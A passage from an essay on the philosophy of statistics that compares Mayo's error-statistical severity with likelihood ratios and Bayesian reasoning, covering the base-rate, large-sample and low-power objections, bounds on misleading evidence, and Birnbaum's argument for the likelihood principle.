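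*Highly probable vs highly probed*, another post by Mayo, acknowledges that Bayesian and error-statistical figures can match in this kind of test. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which favours no temperature over any other, would give "above 151" a posterior probability of 0.84 and "above 153" one of 0.16, the same as their severities. But a flat prior over an endless range of temperatures does not add up to 1, and Mayo doubts that it can represent anyone's beliefs. An engineer who trusted the repair would give "above 151" a different posterior probability, while its severity would stay at 0.84.

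Severities also don't have to follow the rules of probability. The probabilities of "above 151" and "151 or below" must add up to 1, but both claims can have low severity when the thermometer is broken and so tests neither.

### Performance and probativeness

Mayo distinguishes two reasons for caring about error rates. One is performance, or how seldom people who use a method will go wrong in the long run, and the other is probativeness, or how capable a particular test is of revealing a particular mistake. Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high score on an exam that hardly anyone could do so well on without knowing the material. Someone interested in performance would conclude that examiners who always infer mastery from such scores will rarely be wrong, while someone interested in probativeness would conclude that this student has mastered the material, because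 otherwise she would almost certainly have scored lower.

Sometimes people need only good long-run performance. Physicists choosing which of tens of millions of particle collisions to record want a rule that usually keeps the interesting ones. But the engineers want to know about one plant, and a good long-run record answers their question only if it reflects what their readings could have revealed. Mayo therefore considers good performance necessary but not sufficient for a severe test.

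When a biologist sees the same structure through an optical microscope and an electron microscope, Mayo thinks that the agreement is good evidence that the structure is real, and that nobody has to count how often similar agreements have occurred. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how long-run frequencies can then be required. The best answer is that the repetitions can be hypothetical. The biologist needs to know what the microscopes would probably have shown if the structure were an artefact, and can learn this from how they work, without a record of past agreements.

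This answer leaves some room for judgement, because people have to decide which hypothetical repetitions are relevant. *Tour I* mentions astronomers who hoped for 12 photographs of an eclipse and got fewer usable ones. Nobody would assess their result by imagining expeditions that always came back with 12. Mayo's rule is that probativeness takes priority when it conflicts with performance. This rule settles the eclipse case sensibly, but people still have to choose the repetitions when they use it as a guide.

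### The base-rate objection

In 1997 the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson proposed a case in which a severe test seems to support a claim that is almost certainly false. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects everyone who has it but also gives a positive result for 5% of those who don't. A randomly chosen person tests positive. This result agrees with the claim that the person has the disease, and someone without it would have tested negative 95% of the time. The claim therefore seems to pass with a severity of 0.95. But as with tuberculosis, the disease is so rare that most positive results come from healthy people, and the probability that this person has it is about 2%. Howson called the rules behind such inferences "demonstrably unsound".

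Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, replied that error statisticians would not use a significance test here. They use such tests when a hypothesis has no known frequency, as with the mean temperature at the plant. But a randomly chosen patient has a known chance of being ill, and an error statistician can put that chance into Bayes's theorem. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, also argues that such examples lack the basic features of a proper frequentist test.

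Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the exchange and finds Mayo right on this point. R. A. Fisher, who developed significance tests, also distinguished problems that call for Bayes's theorem from those that call for a test. Howson had anticipated the reply and thought it irrelevant, since the positive result still meets the conditions for severity. Dethier answers that errors on problems that a method's own rules exclude don't make the method unsound. That is fair, but the two-part requirement doesn't itself exclude the disease case. Mayo and Spanos exclude it with a separate condition, that a hypothesis can't merely be an event. Anyone using severity therefore has to check first whether a relevant base rate is known.

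The philosopher Peter Achinstein made a more modest objection in 2010. Even if error statisticians commit no fallacy, he could not see how passing a severe test is a good reason to believe a hypothesis unless the hypothesis is also probable. Dethier replies with a lottery of 10,000 tickets. The owner of one ticket can be 99.99% sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that the owner knows this, because the owner would be just as sure if the ticket were the winner. Knowledge seems to require a belief that responds to the truth, and Dethier argues that error probabilities measure how well a method responds to it. This is a reason to care about severity, but it doesn't show that the probabilities of hypotheses are unnecessary. Dethier treats severity and probability as measuring two things that are each necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

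Mayo also used Howson's numbers to argue against him. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 students in a district are not ready for college. Every student who is ready passes an admissions test, and so do 5% of those who aren't. Mary, who lives in the district, passes. If her prior probability of being ready is 1 in 1,000, she still has a 98% chance of being unready. If she had failed, that chance would have been 100%, so she would have been judged unready whether she passed or failed. If she had come from a suburb where half the students are ready, the same pass would have given her a 95% chance of being ready.

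Mayo finds it absurd to treat a pass as an indication that Mary is unready. A likelihoodist would agree, since the pass favours readiness by 20 to 1, and a Bayesian can agree because the pass raised the probability that Mary is ready from 0.1% to about 2%. The dispute is over whether the college should use her neighbours' record to judge her. Dethier points out that where people live often reflects a history of segregation, so a prior based on the district could make the verdict on Mary reflect that unfairness. But Bayesians don't have to use the district's average as their prior, and Dethier concludes that such cases are unlikely to change anyone's mind. Mayo concedes that using the average might give sensible results over many students. If a college admitted every student from the district who passed, about 98% of them would be unready.

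### The large-sample objection

Glymour showed in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026) that severity can fail to converge as data accumulate. Suppose the true mean is exactly 151, so the claim "above 151" is false. The average is as likely to come out above 151 as below it, and the claim's severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. More readings bring the average closer to 151 but shrink the standard error by the same proportion, so the spread of severities doesn't change. Engineers who accept any claim with a severity above 0.95 will accept this false one in 5% of samples, whether they take 100 readings or a million.

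By contrast, with a fixed false-alarm rate, power (the probability of detecting any given excess over 150) approaches 1 as the sample grows. Glymour concludes that severity can reliably separate true claims from false ones in the long run only if the standard for passing also rises towards 1. No single schedule for raising the standard works equally well for excesses of every size, because smaller excesses take more readings to detect.

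The mathematics is correct, but it applies when the true mean lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. If the true mean is 152, a typical severity for "above 151" is 0.84 with 100 readings, 0.98 with 400 and almost 1 with 2,500. If the true mean is 150, the claim is false by one degree, and its typical severity falls from 0.16 to 0.02 and then almost to 0 as the readings increase. With a million readings, the standard error is a hundredth of a degree. Engineers who kept the same threshold would still sometimes accept "above 151" when the mean was exactly 151, but almost never "above 151.1".

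An ordinary significance test has the same property, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still has that rate after a million readings. Glymour draws this parallel and notes that a significance tester would have to lower the rate as the sample grew. Likewise, a severity of 0.95 gives the same protection against a borderline error in a huge study as in a small one, so researchers who want more protection have to set a higher standard.

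### The low-power objection

A different problem is that small studies can give high severity to false claims. In *Inflated Effect Sizes and Underpowered Tests*, Rochefort-Maranda (2017) simulated two groups of 10 measurements whose true means differed by only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 6. In one simulated dataset, the observed difference was 4.25, more than 400 times the true difference, and the p-value was 0.036. The false claim that the true difference exceeded 0.1 passed with a severity of 0.961.

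Rochefort-Maranda argues that this is to be expected when a test has low power. Only an unusually large observed difference can then reach significance, so significant results exaggerate the true effect. Severity rises with the observed difference, so it seems to be exaggerated too. Rochefort-Maranda's remedy is to use more powerful tests or repeat the experiment.

Mayo answers in *A statistically significant result indicates H’ (μ > μ’) when POW(μ’) is low* by returning to the water plant. Suppose the true mean is 150.01 and the sample average is 152. The observed excess over 150 is 200 times the true one, but a severe tester would not infer that the mean is 152. At a severity of 0.975, the tester would infer only that it is above 150.04. This is also false, but by only 0.03 degrees, and such errors occur in no more than 2.5% of samples. The possibility of an unlucky sample is not an objection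 to the method, because the method accounts for how often such samples occur. The post also quotes Spanos (2022), who complains that 10 simulated observations are too few and that Rochefort-Maranda found the misleading dataset by searching through simulations for one.

These replies work if people see the results of every study, but not if they see only the significant ones. Suppose a journal publishes averages of 152 or more and rejects the rest. If the true mean is 150.01, the false claim that the mean is above 150.5 will appear to pass with a severity of at least 0.93 in every published study. The low error rate applies to all samples, but the journal's readers see only the misleading ones.

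In the comments under Mayo's post, one reader proposed including this filter in the calculation. At the plant, a published average of 153 would then support "above 151" with a severity of 0.86 instead of 0.98. A published average of exactly 152 would support nothing, since the journal could not have published a lower one. In the reader's simulations of Rochefort-Maranda's example, no claim that the effect exceeded some positive amount had a corrected severity above 0.3. The reader suggested using half the data to look for a significant effect and the other half to estimate its size.

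Mayo regards selective reporting as a separate problem from low power, and the calculation supports that view. If the engineers report every result, then the lower the test's power against a given temperature, the less often a significant average would occur at that temperature, and the better evidence such an average is that the water is warmer. But low power and selective reporting often go together. Rochefort-Maranda is right that a reader shouldn't take a high severity from a small published study at face value without knowing whether a non-significant result would have been reported.

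### Checking the assumptions

Every severity calculation so far assumes that the 100 readings are independent, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 10. Until someone has checked such assumptions, Mayo calls a high severity an "indication" and does not count it as evidence. The engineers in *Tour I* plan another round of readings before they act.

The check can change the answer. Suppose the engineers took many of their readings close together, during the same warm or cool spells, so that all 100 carry only as much information as 25 independent ones. The standard error is then 2 degrees instead of 1. The severity of "above 150" drops from 0.98 to 0.84, and that of "above 151" from 0.84 to 0.69. The likelihood ratio for 153 over 150 also falls, from 4.5 to about 1.5, so likelihoodists have as much reason as severe testers to care whether the readings are independent.

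Mayo thinks significance tests have an advantage in checking the model itself. A likelihood ratio between two temperatures assumes the same model for both, so it can't reveal that the model is wrong. A likelihoodist could compare the model with a specific rival, but would first have to think of one. With a significance test, the engineers can calculate how often independent readings would show such long warm spells, without specifying exactly how the readings depend on one another. The Bayesian statistician George Box also thought that significance tests were needed to formally justify checks of a model's fit. Sometimes the problem is obvious without a formal test. In criticising severity, Van Dongen and colleagues imagine the same average of 152 at a plant whose normal temperature is 100. Mayo replies that a result about 50 standard errors too high would lead the engineers to suspect their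 thermometers.

Even a sound model supports only claims about the quantity it describes. Good evidence that the water is above 150 is not necessarily good evidence that the repair failed, since a heatwave might have warmed the water before it reached the plant. Astronomers faced the same problem when they photographed stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919. Under Newton's theory, the sun's gravity could shift the stars' apparent positions by up to 0.87 seconds of arc, and Einstein's theory predicted twice as much. Finding a shift larger than 0.87 seconds did not show that gravity had caused it. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes, some of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, and the astronomers had to test each one separately.

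## How often likelihood ratios mislead, and whether that changes what they say

Severity is calculated from error rates. A likelihood ratio can be calculated without them, but it still has error rates. If the water is at 150 degrees, an unlucky set of readings can favour 153 by a factor of 8 or more. Royall calls this misleading evidence. The data strongly favour the wrong hypothesis even though nobody has made a mistake in the measurements or the arithmetic.

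### The universal bound

Strongly misleading evidence is rare when both hypotheses are simple, one of them is true, and the researcher chose them before seeing the data. Rohde (2014), in *Pure Likelihood Methods*, gives a short proof. Let f₀(x) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to a result x, and f₁(x) the probability that the false one gives to it. Let M be the set of results that favour the false hypothesis by a ratio of at least k. For every result in M, f₀(x) is at most f₁(x)/k. Adding up these probabilities over M gives

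$$P_0(M) = \sum_{x \in M} f_0(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in M} f_1(x) = \frac{P_1(M)}{k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

The last step holds because P₁(M) is a probability and can't exceed 1. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. So the probability that the data are at least 8 times as likely under a false hypothesis as under the true one is at most 1/8, and the probability that they are at least 32 times as likely is at most 1/32. Statisticians call this limit the universal bound because it applies to any pair of distributions and any sample size. It holds even if someone recalculates the ratio after every observation and waits for it to reach k.

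Royall's urn example reaches the bound exactly. Drawing three white balls in a row favours the all-white urn over the half-white urn by a likelihood ratio of 8, and the probability of drawing three in a row from the half-white urn is 1/8.

Pruss (2012), in *How likely am I to be misled?*, restates the bound in terms of belief. If someone starts with even odds on a true hypothesis, the chance that the data will lower its probability to p or less is at most p/(1 − p). For example, the chance of ending up 10% confident or less in the hypothesis is at most 11%.

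Weakly misleading evidence can be much more common. Pruss imagines a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100. It picks 1 with probability 0.02 and is equally likely to pick any of the others. In 98% of runs it picks a number other than 1, which favours the false hypothesis that the machine is unbiased, but by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

### A smaller bound for a normal mean

With normally distributed measurements, misleading evidence is much rarer than the universal bound allows. Let δ be the distance between the two hypothesised means, in standard errors. If one of them is true, the probability that the data favour the other by at least k is

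$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{\ln k}{\delta}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At the plant, 150 and 153 are three standard errors apart. The average has to reach about 152.2 to favour 153 by a factor of 8, and if the true mean is 150 this happens in 1.4% of samples.

Rohde shows that the formula is largest when δ = √(2 ln k), where it equals Φ(−√(2 ln k)). This is 0.021 for k = 8 and 0.004 for k = 32. If the engineers choose the sample size and rival temperature in advance, the chance of misleading evidence cannot exceed these figures.

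Royall named the formula the "bump function" because the chance of misleading evidence rises to a peak and then falls. The table shows this for a comparison of 153 with 150 when the true mean is 150. Evidence counts as weak if neither temperature's likelihood is at least 8 times the other's.

| Number of readings | Strong evidence for 153 (misleading) | Weak evidence | Strong evidence for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
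| 10 | 0.4% | 95% | 4% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 72% | 26% |
| 46 | 2.1% | 48% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 20% | 79% |
| 400 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

More data can make misleading evidence more common. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, explain that a very small sample rarely gives strong evidence for anything. With 10 readings, the average would have to reach 158.4 to favour 153 by a factor of 8. With 46 readings, an average of 153 is enough, so some averages that would be inconclusive with 10 readings are misleading with 46. In larger samples the required average gets closer to 151.5, the midpoint between the two hypotheses, but stays above it, while the sample averages cluster more tightly around 150, so misleading evidence eventually becomes rarer. The combined chance of weak or misleading evidence falls throughout as the sample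 grows.

These probabilities help in planning a study. Rohde considers a study meant to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The usual calculation, with a Type I error rate of 5% and power of 80%, calls for 25 observations. But if the difference is real, a study of that size has a 34% chance of failing to favour it by a factor of 8. If the water is at 153, the engineers have a 21% chance of the same failure with 100 readings, and would need about 200 to reduce it to 5%.

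### Fitted rivals and composite hypotheses

The proof uses the same f₁ for every possible result, so it does not cover a rival chosen to fit the data. Suppose the engineers always compare 150 with whatever average they observe. The ratio is then e^(z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the average and 150. If the true mean is 150, this ratio reaches 8 in 4.1% of samples. That is twice the maximum for a rival chosen in advance, though still less than 1 in 8.

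The problem gets worse with more quantities to fit. Suppose the plant has ten outlets, all at exactly 150, and the engineers take a separate set of readings at each. They compare the truth with the hypothesis that every outlet's true mean equals its observed average. This false hypothesis has at least 8 times the likelihood of the truth in 94% of samples. The ticket machine is a more extreme case, because a hypothesis fitted to its first run always has 1,024 times the likelihood of random selection.

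One remedy is to penalise a hypothesis for its flexibility. The Akaike information criterion, which ecologists often use to choose between models, in effect divides a model's likelihood by e (about 2.7) for each value that the researcher fits to the data. With ten fitted averages, this penalty reduces the rate of misleading ratios from 94% to 0.7%. But the rate stays at 0.7% however many readings the engineers take, much as a Type I error rate does. Dennis and colleagues prefer penalties that grow with the sample, such as the one in Schwarz's criterion, because the rate then falls to zero as the sample grows. They present such criteria as extensions of the likelihood ratio, but use error rates to choose between the criteria.

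Mayo adds that the universal bound would not hold for composite hypotheses, which is partly right. The bound still holds if the true hypothesis is simple and the Bayesian fixes the rival's prior weights in advance, because the weighted average of the rival's distributions is a single distribution. But if the true hypothesis is composite, it can be true in more than one way, and the bound limits only the average error rate across those ways.

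For example, suppose an engineer expects a successful repair to bring the mean water temperature down to 140. The hypothesis that the repair worked gives 99% of its weight to a mean of 140 and 1% to 150, and the rival hypothesis is that the mean is 152. If the mean is 150, the repair has worked, but the readings favour the rival by a factor of 8 or more in 60% of samples because the engineer gave so little weight to 150.

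### When neither hypothesis is true

Suppose the engineers also compare 150 with 153 when the true mean is 151.4, slightly closer to 150. With 100 readings, there is a 21% chance that the data favour 153 by a factor of at least 8. The chance rises to 30% at about 700 readings and is still 14% at 10,000, although it eventually falls to zero. If the true mean is exactly 151.5, the two hypotheses are equally wrong. With 10,000 readings, there is then a 94% chance of strong evidence for one of them, and the evidence is equally likely to favour either.

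Dennis and colleagues extend the idea of misleading evidence to cases where both hypotheses are false. They count evidence as misleading if it strongly favors the hypothesis further from the truth. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the truth over the hypothesis. They argue that likelihood ratios work better than significance tests when hypotheses are false.

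In their example, an event has a probability of 0.65, and the two candidate values for that probability are 0.75 and 0.50. On their measure, 0.75 is slightly closer to the truth. A test of 0.75 against 0.50 with a nominal Type I error rate of 5% rejects 0.75 about 70% of the time with 100 trials, and almost always with many more. By their formula, the chance that the data favour 0.50 by a factor of 8 peaks at about 21% and then falls to zero as the number of trials grows.

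This comparison puts significance tests at a disadvantage because it makes them choose between two exact values that are both wrong. Mayo wants the two hypotheses to cover every possibility. In a test of "0.75 or more" against "less than 0.75", rejecting the first would be correct. Dennis and colleagues accept this but reply that the statistical model may be wrong, for instance if the probability varies from trial to trial. They add that a wrong model can distort severities as well.

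It can distort likelihood ratios too. Suppose, as before, that the 100 temperature readings carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, but the engineers don't realise this. The false-alarm rate at 150 rises from 2.3% to 16%. The chance of a ratio of at least 8 for 153 rises from 1.4% to 14%, above the universal bound. Both engineers therefore need to check the model before they rely on their error rates.

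### Planning a study and interpreting its result

Royall accepts such calculations for planning, but in a passage Mayo quotes, he writes that once the data are in, "these probabilities are not relevant for interpreting the results".

One can defend this view with the table of sample sizes. Suppose one crew takes 10 readings, another takes 46, and each gets a ratio of exactly 8 for 153 over 150. If the mean was 150, the second crew was about five times as likely to get misleading evidence, but its result is no less trustworthy. Imagine many plants, half of them at 150 and half at 153. Among those whose readings give a ratio of exactly 8, eight in nine are at 153, whether the crews took 10 readings or 46. Up to 46 readings, larger samples give misleading evidence more often only because they give strong evidence more often, whether misleading or not.

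Pearson and Neyman took the opposite view in 1930. They argued, as quoted in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)*, that nobody can say whether a likelihood ratio is large or small without finding out "how often such values appear" when the tested hypothesis is true. At the plant, if the mean is 150, the probability of a likelihood ratio for 153 over 150 at least as high as the observed 4.5 is 0.023, which is the colleague's p-value.

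Dennis and colleagues describe the same connection more generally. In their view, the ratio measures the evidence, and the p-value is the probability that evidence at least this strong would be misleading. A researcher can then report an error rate for a finished study without treating that rate as a measure of the evidence's strength.

Pearson and Neyman's demand is most convincing when rivals differ in flexibility. A false rival reaches a likelihood ratio of 8 over the truth in at most 2.1% of samples if it is one temperature chosen in advance, but in 94% if it consists of ten fitted averages. Someone who hears only that the ratio reached 8 can't tell whether that was rare or almost inevitable.

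Royall replies that people confuse evidence with belief in this kind of case. The hypothesis fitted to the ten outlets specifies one of a huge number of possible combinations of temperatures, so it starts out very improbable and remains improbable after a ratio of 8. Mayo objects in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* that this uses prior opinions to solve a problem that an account of evidence should solve. A researcher who likes the fitted hypothesis may not give it a low prior. Mayo also thinks likelihoodists dismiss error rates too quickly because they assume error rates are useful only for limiting wrong actions in the long run. If a procedure almost always finds a better-fitting rival, that is a reason to doubt the one it found this time.

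Mayo also appeals to a principle from David Cox and David Hinkley's *Theoretical Statistics* (1974). They held that we should not follow procedures that, for some possible parameter values, would give "misleading conclusions most of the time" in hypothetical repetitions. Mayo uses this principle to reject the inference from an average of 152 to a mean above 153. The engineer who expected 140 also seems to violate it, since if the mean were 150, the readings would mislead that engineer 60% of the time.

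Pure likelihoodists can avoid the engineer's mistake, because they don't average over temperatures with prior weights. They can't dismiss the example of the ten outlets in the same way, because the fitted rival is a simple hypothesis. Their best reply is that someone who reports that the data favour the ten fitted averages over 150 by a factor of 8 has not concluded that the outlets differ. This reply works if the report stops there, but not if the researcher calls the result strong evidence of a difference between outlets, as readers will naturally take it to be.

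The principle is also easy to satisfy. A procedure that misleads people 40% of the time at every parameter value would meet it. So it rules out the worst procedures, but it doesn't establish how low an error rate should be.

### Why Birnbaum and Hacking changed their minds

Some early supporters of likelihood came to share Pearson and Neyman's concern. The statistician Allan Birnbaum published a famous argument for the likelihood principle in 1962. By 1969 he had concluded that likelihoods let researchers assess and control the probability of misinterpreting data only in the "severely restricted case" of a parameter with two possible values. Mayo says this is the main reason Birnbaum, Hacking and the statistician George Barnard had all rejected likelihoodism by about 1972.

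Birnbaum also described a supposed counterexample to the likelihood principle in 1969. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) argues that the usual analysis of this example mishandles a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the data but is not under study. The paper finds that correcting this removes the apparent conflict between the principle and intuition. This may answer this counterexample, but it doesn't extend the universal bound beyond the cases the proof covers.

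Birnbaum later proposed what he called the confidence concept of evidence. As Rohde reports it, a concept of evidence is plausible only if, using it, we would seldom find strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and would find such evidence much more often when the hypothesis is true.

The engineers' comparison of 153 with 150 does well by this standard. With 100 readings, they find strong evidence for 153 in 1.4% of samples if the mean is 150, and in 79% if it is 153. With 10 readings, the figures are 0.4% and 4%, so they are seldom misled but also seldom learn much. The ten fitted averages fail because the likelihood ratio favors them over the truth by a factor of 8 in 94% of samples. Rohde concludes that likelihood ratios can satisfy the confidence concept in certain cases if there are enough observations.

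Birnbaum's confidence concept is a requirement for methods, and it doesn't measure how strong the evidence is in a particular result. Averages of 152.2 and 154 would both count as strong evidence for 153 over 150, but the likelihood ratio is 8 for the first and about 1,800 for the second. A supporter of the requirement could therefore still use likelihood ratios to grade the evidence wherever the ratios meet the requirement.

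Hacking had a different complaint. Besides the captured tanks, he discussed a single measurement from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown in his 1972 review. Suppose the engineers take one reading of 152 degrees. The likelihood of a mean of 152 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is 100 times that of the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood keeps rising as the standard deviation shrinks, so the best-supported hypothesis is that readings don't vary at all. Hacking called this "monstrous". If the engineers already know that the standard deviation is at least 1, the best-supported value is exactly 1, which is hardly more sensible.

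This is partly because there is so little data, since a second reading that differed from the first would rule out zero variation. But it is also a clear failure of error control, because whatever the first reading is, the likelihood ratio will favour a hypothesis centred on it with a tiny spread by a large factor. Mayo notes in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* that Hacking seemed less concerned about this than about whether equal ratios mean the same thing in different problems. At the time, he still thought of error control as a matter of long-run performance.

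### What the bound gives likelihoodists

Supporters sometimes present the error rates of likelihood ratios as an advantage. The abstract of a talk making a practical case for the ratios, published by Vanderbilt University's medical centre (VUMC), describes the frequency of misleading evidence as "naturally bounded and controllable". This is true when the two hypotheses are simple and fixed in advance, and one of them is correct. A likelihoodist will then rarely be badly misled, even without calculating error rates.

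The bound is harder to use as an answer to Mayo. If Royall is right about interpretation, the bound may be a good reason to adopt likelihood ratios, but it can't be part of why a particular ratio of 8 is strong evidence. A likelihoodist who defends that ratio by saying it would rarely occur by mistake has accepted Pearson and Neyman's argument.

Error control is therefore better seen as a by-product of likelihood ratios in a narrow case. Royall's view of interpretation holds up well there, as the example of the crews with 10 and 46 readings shows. In other cases, a high ratio may come from a flexible rival hypothesis, badly chosen prior weights, or a comparison of two false hypotheses.

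The bound also covers only one way of being misled. Mayo points out that Royall calls evidence misleading when an honest sample happens to be unrepresentative. He doesn't use the term for cases where researchers search for a rival that fits and then report the ratio as if they had chosen the rival beforehand. With a single outlet, an observed average of 152.2 favours 152.2 over 150 by a factor of about 11, whether the engineers named 152.2 a month earlier or read it off their results. The universal bound applies only if they named it earlier, and readers can't tell from the ratio whether they did.

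## Deciding whether the sampling plan belongs to the evidence

Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. Let θ be the coin's chance of landing heads. To find the p-value for the null hypothesis that the coin is fair (θ = 0.5), a researcher has to know why the tossing stopped at 12.

If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least as extreme as nine heads are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. A fair coin gives one of these with probability 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are nine or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include no more than two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 0.033, for a fair coin. At the usual 5% threshold, the same tosses are statistically significant under the three-tails plan but not under the twelve-toss plan.

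| | Twelve tosses planned | Stop at the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of θ | 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ | 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ |
| Likelihood ratio, 0.75 over 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| P-value for θ = 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Severity of "θ is above 0.5" | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Severity of "θ is above 0.6" | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The numbers of possible orders for nine heads and three tails are 220 under one plan and 55 under the other. The three-tails plan allows only a quarter of the orders because the last toss must be a tail. The orders it excludes account for the whole gap between the p-values, because the probability of a result more extreme than nine heads is 79/4,096 under both plans. The researcher saw only one order, and a fair coin gives that sequence with probability 1/4,096 under either plan.

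### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two results carry the same evidence about a parameter if one likelihood function is a constant multiple of the other. Unlike the law of likelihood, the principle doesn't measure how strong that evidence is. For the coin, the constant is 4, so the two results are equivalent as evidence by this principle. A severe tester disagrees, because a fair coin would have given a less impressive result 97% of the time under the three-tails plan and 93% of the time under the twelve-toss plan. The claim that the coin favours heads has therefore passed a slightly more severe test under the three-tails plan.

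Bayesians who use the same prior for both plans have to accept the principle, because the factor of 4 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes's theorem and cancels. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* extends this result to people whose degrees of belief don't obey all the usual laws of probability. It suggests that rejecting the Bayesian view of stopping rules may mean rejecting very weak standards of coherence.

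Some Bayesians, however, choose a default prior that depends on the sampling plan. Jeffreys's prior, a common default, gives a posterior mean for θ of 0.73 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.76 under the three-tails plan. Mayo (2013) points out in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that these Bayesians concede that they violate the likelihood principle.

This need not trouble error statisticians, who don't use priors. Birnbaum's argument was more threatening because it seemed to derive the principle from two assumptions they already accepted.

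### Birnbaum's argument

One assumption, the sufficiency principle, is that two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given its value, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ. With 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because all 220 orders of nine heads and three tails, for example, are equally probable for any θ.

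The other assumption is the conditionality principle, which Birnbaum supported with an example from a 1958 paper by Cox. A coin flip decides which of two instruments measures a quantity. Measurements from the precise instrument have a standard deviation of 1, and those from the crude one have a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose the flip selects the crude instrument, which reads 2, and the null hypothesis is that the true value is zero. The one-sided p-value is 0.50 for the crude instrument and would have been 0.02 for the precise one. Averaging over the coin flip gives 0.26, which makes the reading look more informative than it is. Cox thought it irrelevant that the flip might have selected the precise instrument.

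A mixture is an experiment in which chance determines which of several other experiments is run. Under the conditionality principle, the result of a mixture provides the same evidence as it would if the chosen experiment had been run on its own. Birnbaum's 1962 argument combines the two principles as follows.

1. Imagine that the flip of another fair coin chose between the twelve-toss plan and the three-tails plan.
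2. By conditionality, nine heads under the twelve-toss plan in this mixture carries the same evidence as nine heads for a researcher who had always planned 12 tosses. The same goes for the three-tails plan.
3. Suppose a report from the mixture gives nine heads and three tails but omits the plan. The probability that the plan was the twelve-toss one is 220/275, or 0.8, whatever the value of θ. Learning the plan would therefore reveal nothing more about θ, so the shortened report is a sufficient summary. By sufficiency, the two results carry the same evidence within the mixture.
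4. Nine heads and three tails therefore carry the same evidence under either plan on its own.

Write Ev for the evidence in a result, E₁ and E₂ for the twelve-toss and three-tails experiments, x and y for their results, and M for the mixture. The argument is then a chain of equalities:

$$\mathrm{Ev}(E_1, x) = \mathrm{Ev}(M, (E_1, x)) = \mathrm{Ev}(M, (E_2, y)) = \mathrm{Ev}(E_2, y).$$

The outer equalities follow from conditionality, and the middle one follows from sufficiency. The same chain connects any two results with proportional likelihood functions, so it yields the whole likelihood principle. If the argument is valid, frequentists who accept both principles can't treat p-values, confidence levels or severities as measures of evidence.

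### Does the argument work against a frequentist?

Mayo objects to the chain's two middle terms. A frequentist who analyses the mixture as a whole averages the two p-values and gets 0.053 for either result. The middle equality is then true, but the outer ones are false, since neither 0.073 nor 0.033 equals 0.053. A frequentist who uses only the plan that the coin selected makes the outer equalities true, but the middle one then requires 0.073 to equal 0.033. The middle equality could hold for every such pair only if the likelihood principle were already true. Mayo concludes that the argument is either unsound or circular.

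Earlier critics, including the statisticians Durbin and Kalbfleisch, had blocked the proof by restricting its principles. In *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) claims to block it without changing them. Her objection doesn't depend on the mixture being imaginary, since she is willing to suppose that a coin really did choose between the plans.

The statistician Philip Dawid replied in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) that Mayo's conditionality principle isn't Birnbaum's. Birnbaum's principle is a two-way equivalence, while Dawid reads Mayo's as a one-way instruction to analyse the experiment that took place. Mayo denies changing the principle and points out that Birnbaum's definition includes "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment". But Mayo agrees that the step from the two principles to the likelihood principle can be viewed as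 a theorem, and disputes only whether Birnbaum can use it to establish the likelihood principle.

Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, attribute the difference to the sufficiency principle instead. Birnbaum's version constrains the conclusion a person finally draws, while Mayo's constrains only the output of a method. One such output is the 0.053 from averaging, which someone who follows the conditionality principle would never report.

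The coin example supports their diagnosis. Suppose a flip actually chooses the plan, and a frequentist reports a p-value of 0.073 after the twelve-toss plan and 0.033 after the three-tails plan. The two results come from one experiment and share a sufficient summary, so drawing different conclusions from them violates Birnbaum's sufficiency principle but not Mayo's. The proof is valid for the principles Birnbaum stated, but a frequentist can still hold the weaker pair of principles without contradiction.

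The frequentist also has a reason to prefer the weaker pair. When 12 tosses are planned, a sufficient summary leaves out the order of the heads, which seems irrelevant to how well the tosses tested the coin. In the mixture, it leaves out the sampling plan, which a frequentist thinks does affect how good the test was. Birnbaum's defenders reply that the name of the plan has the same probability whatever the chance of heads, so it can't be evidence about that chance. This returns the argument to the original disagreement.

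Michael Evans, another commentator, argued in a *Discussion* of the same title (2014) that Birnbaum's result has misled people into thinking they shouldn't check their models. In *Midnight with Birnbaum Happy New Year 2025* (2025), Mayo still considered the likelihood principle "more central than ever" to criticisms of error statistics.

### Gandenberger's proof

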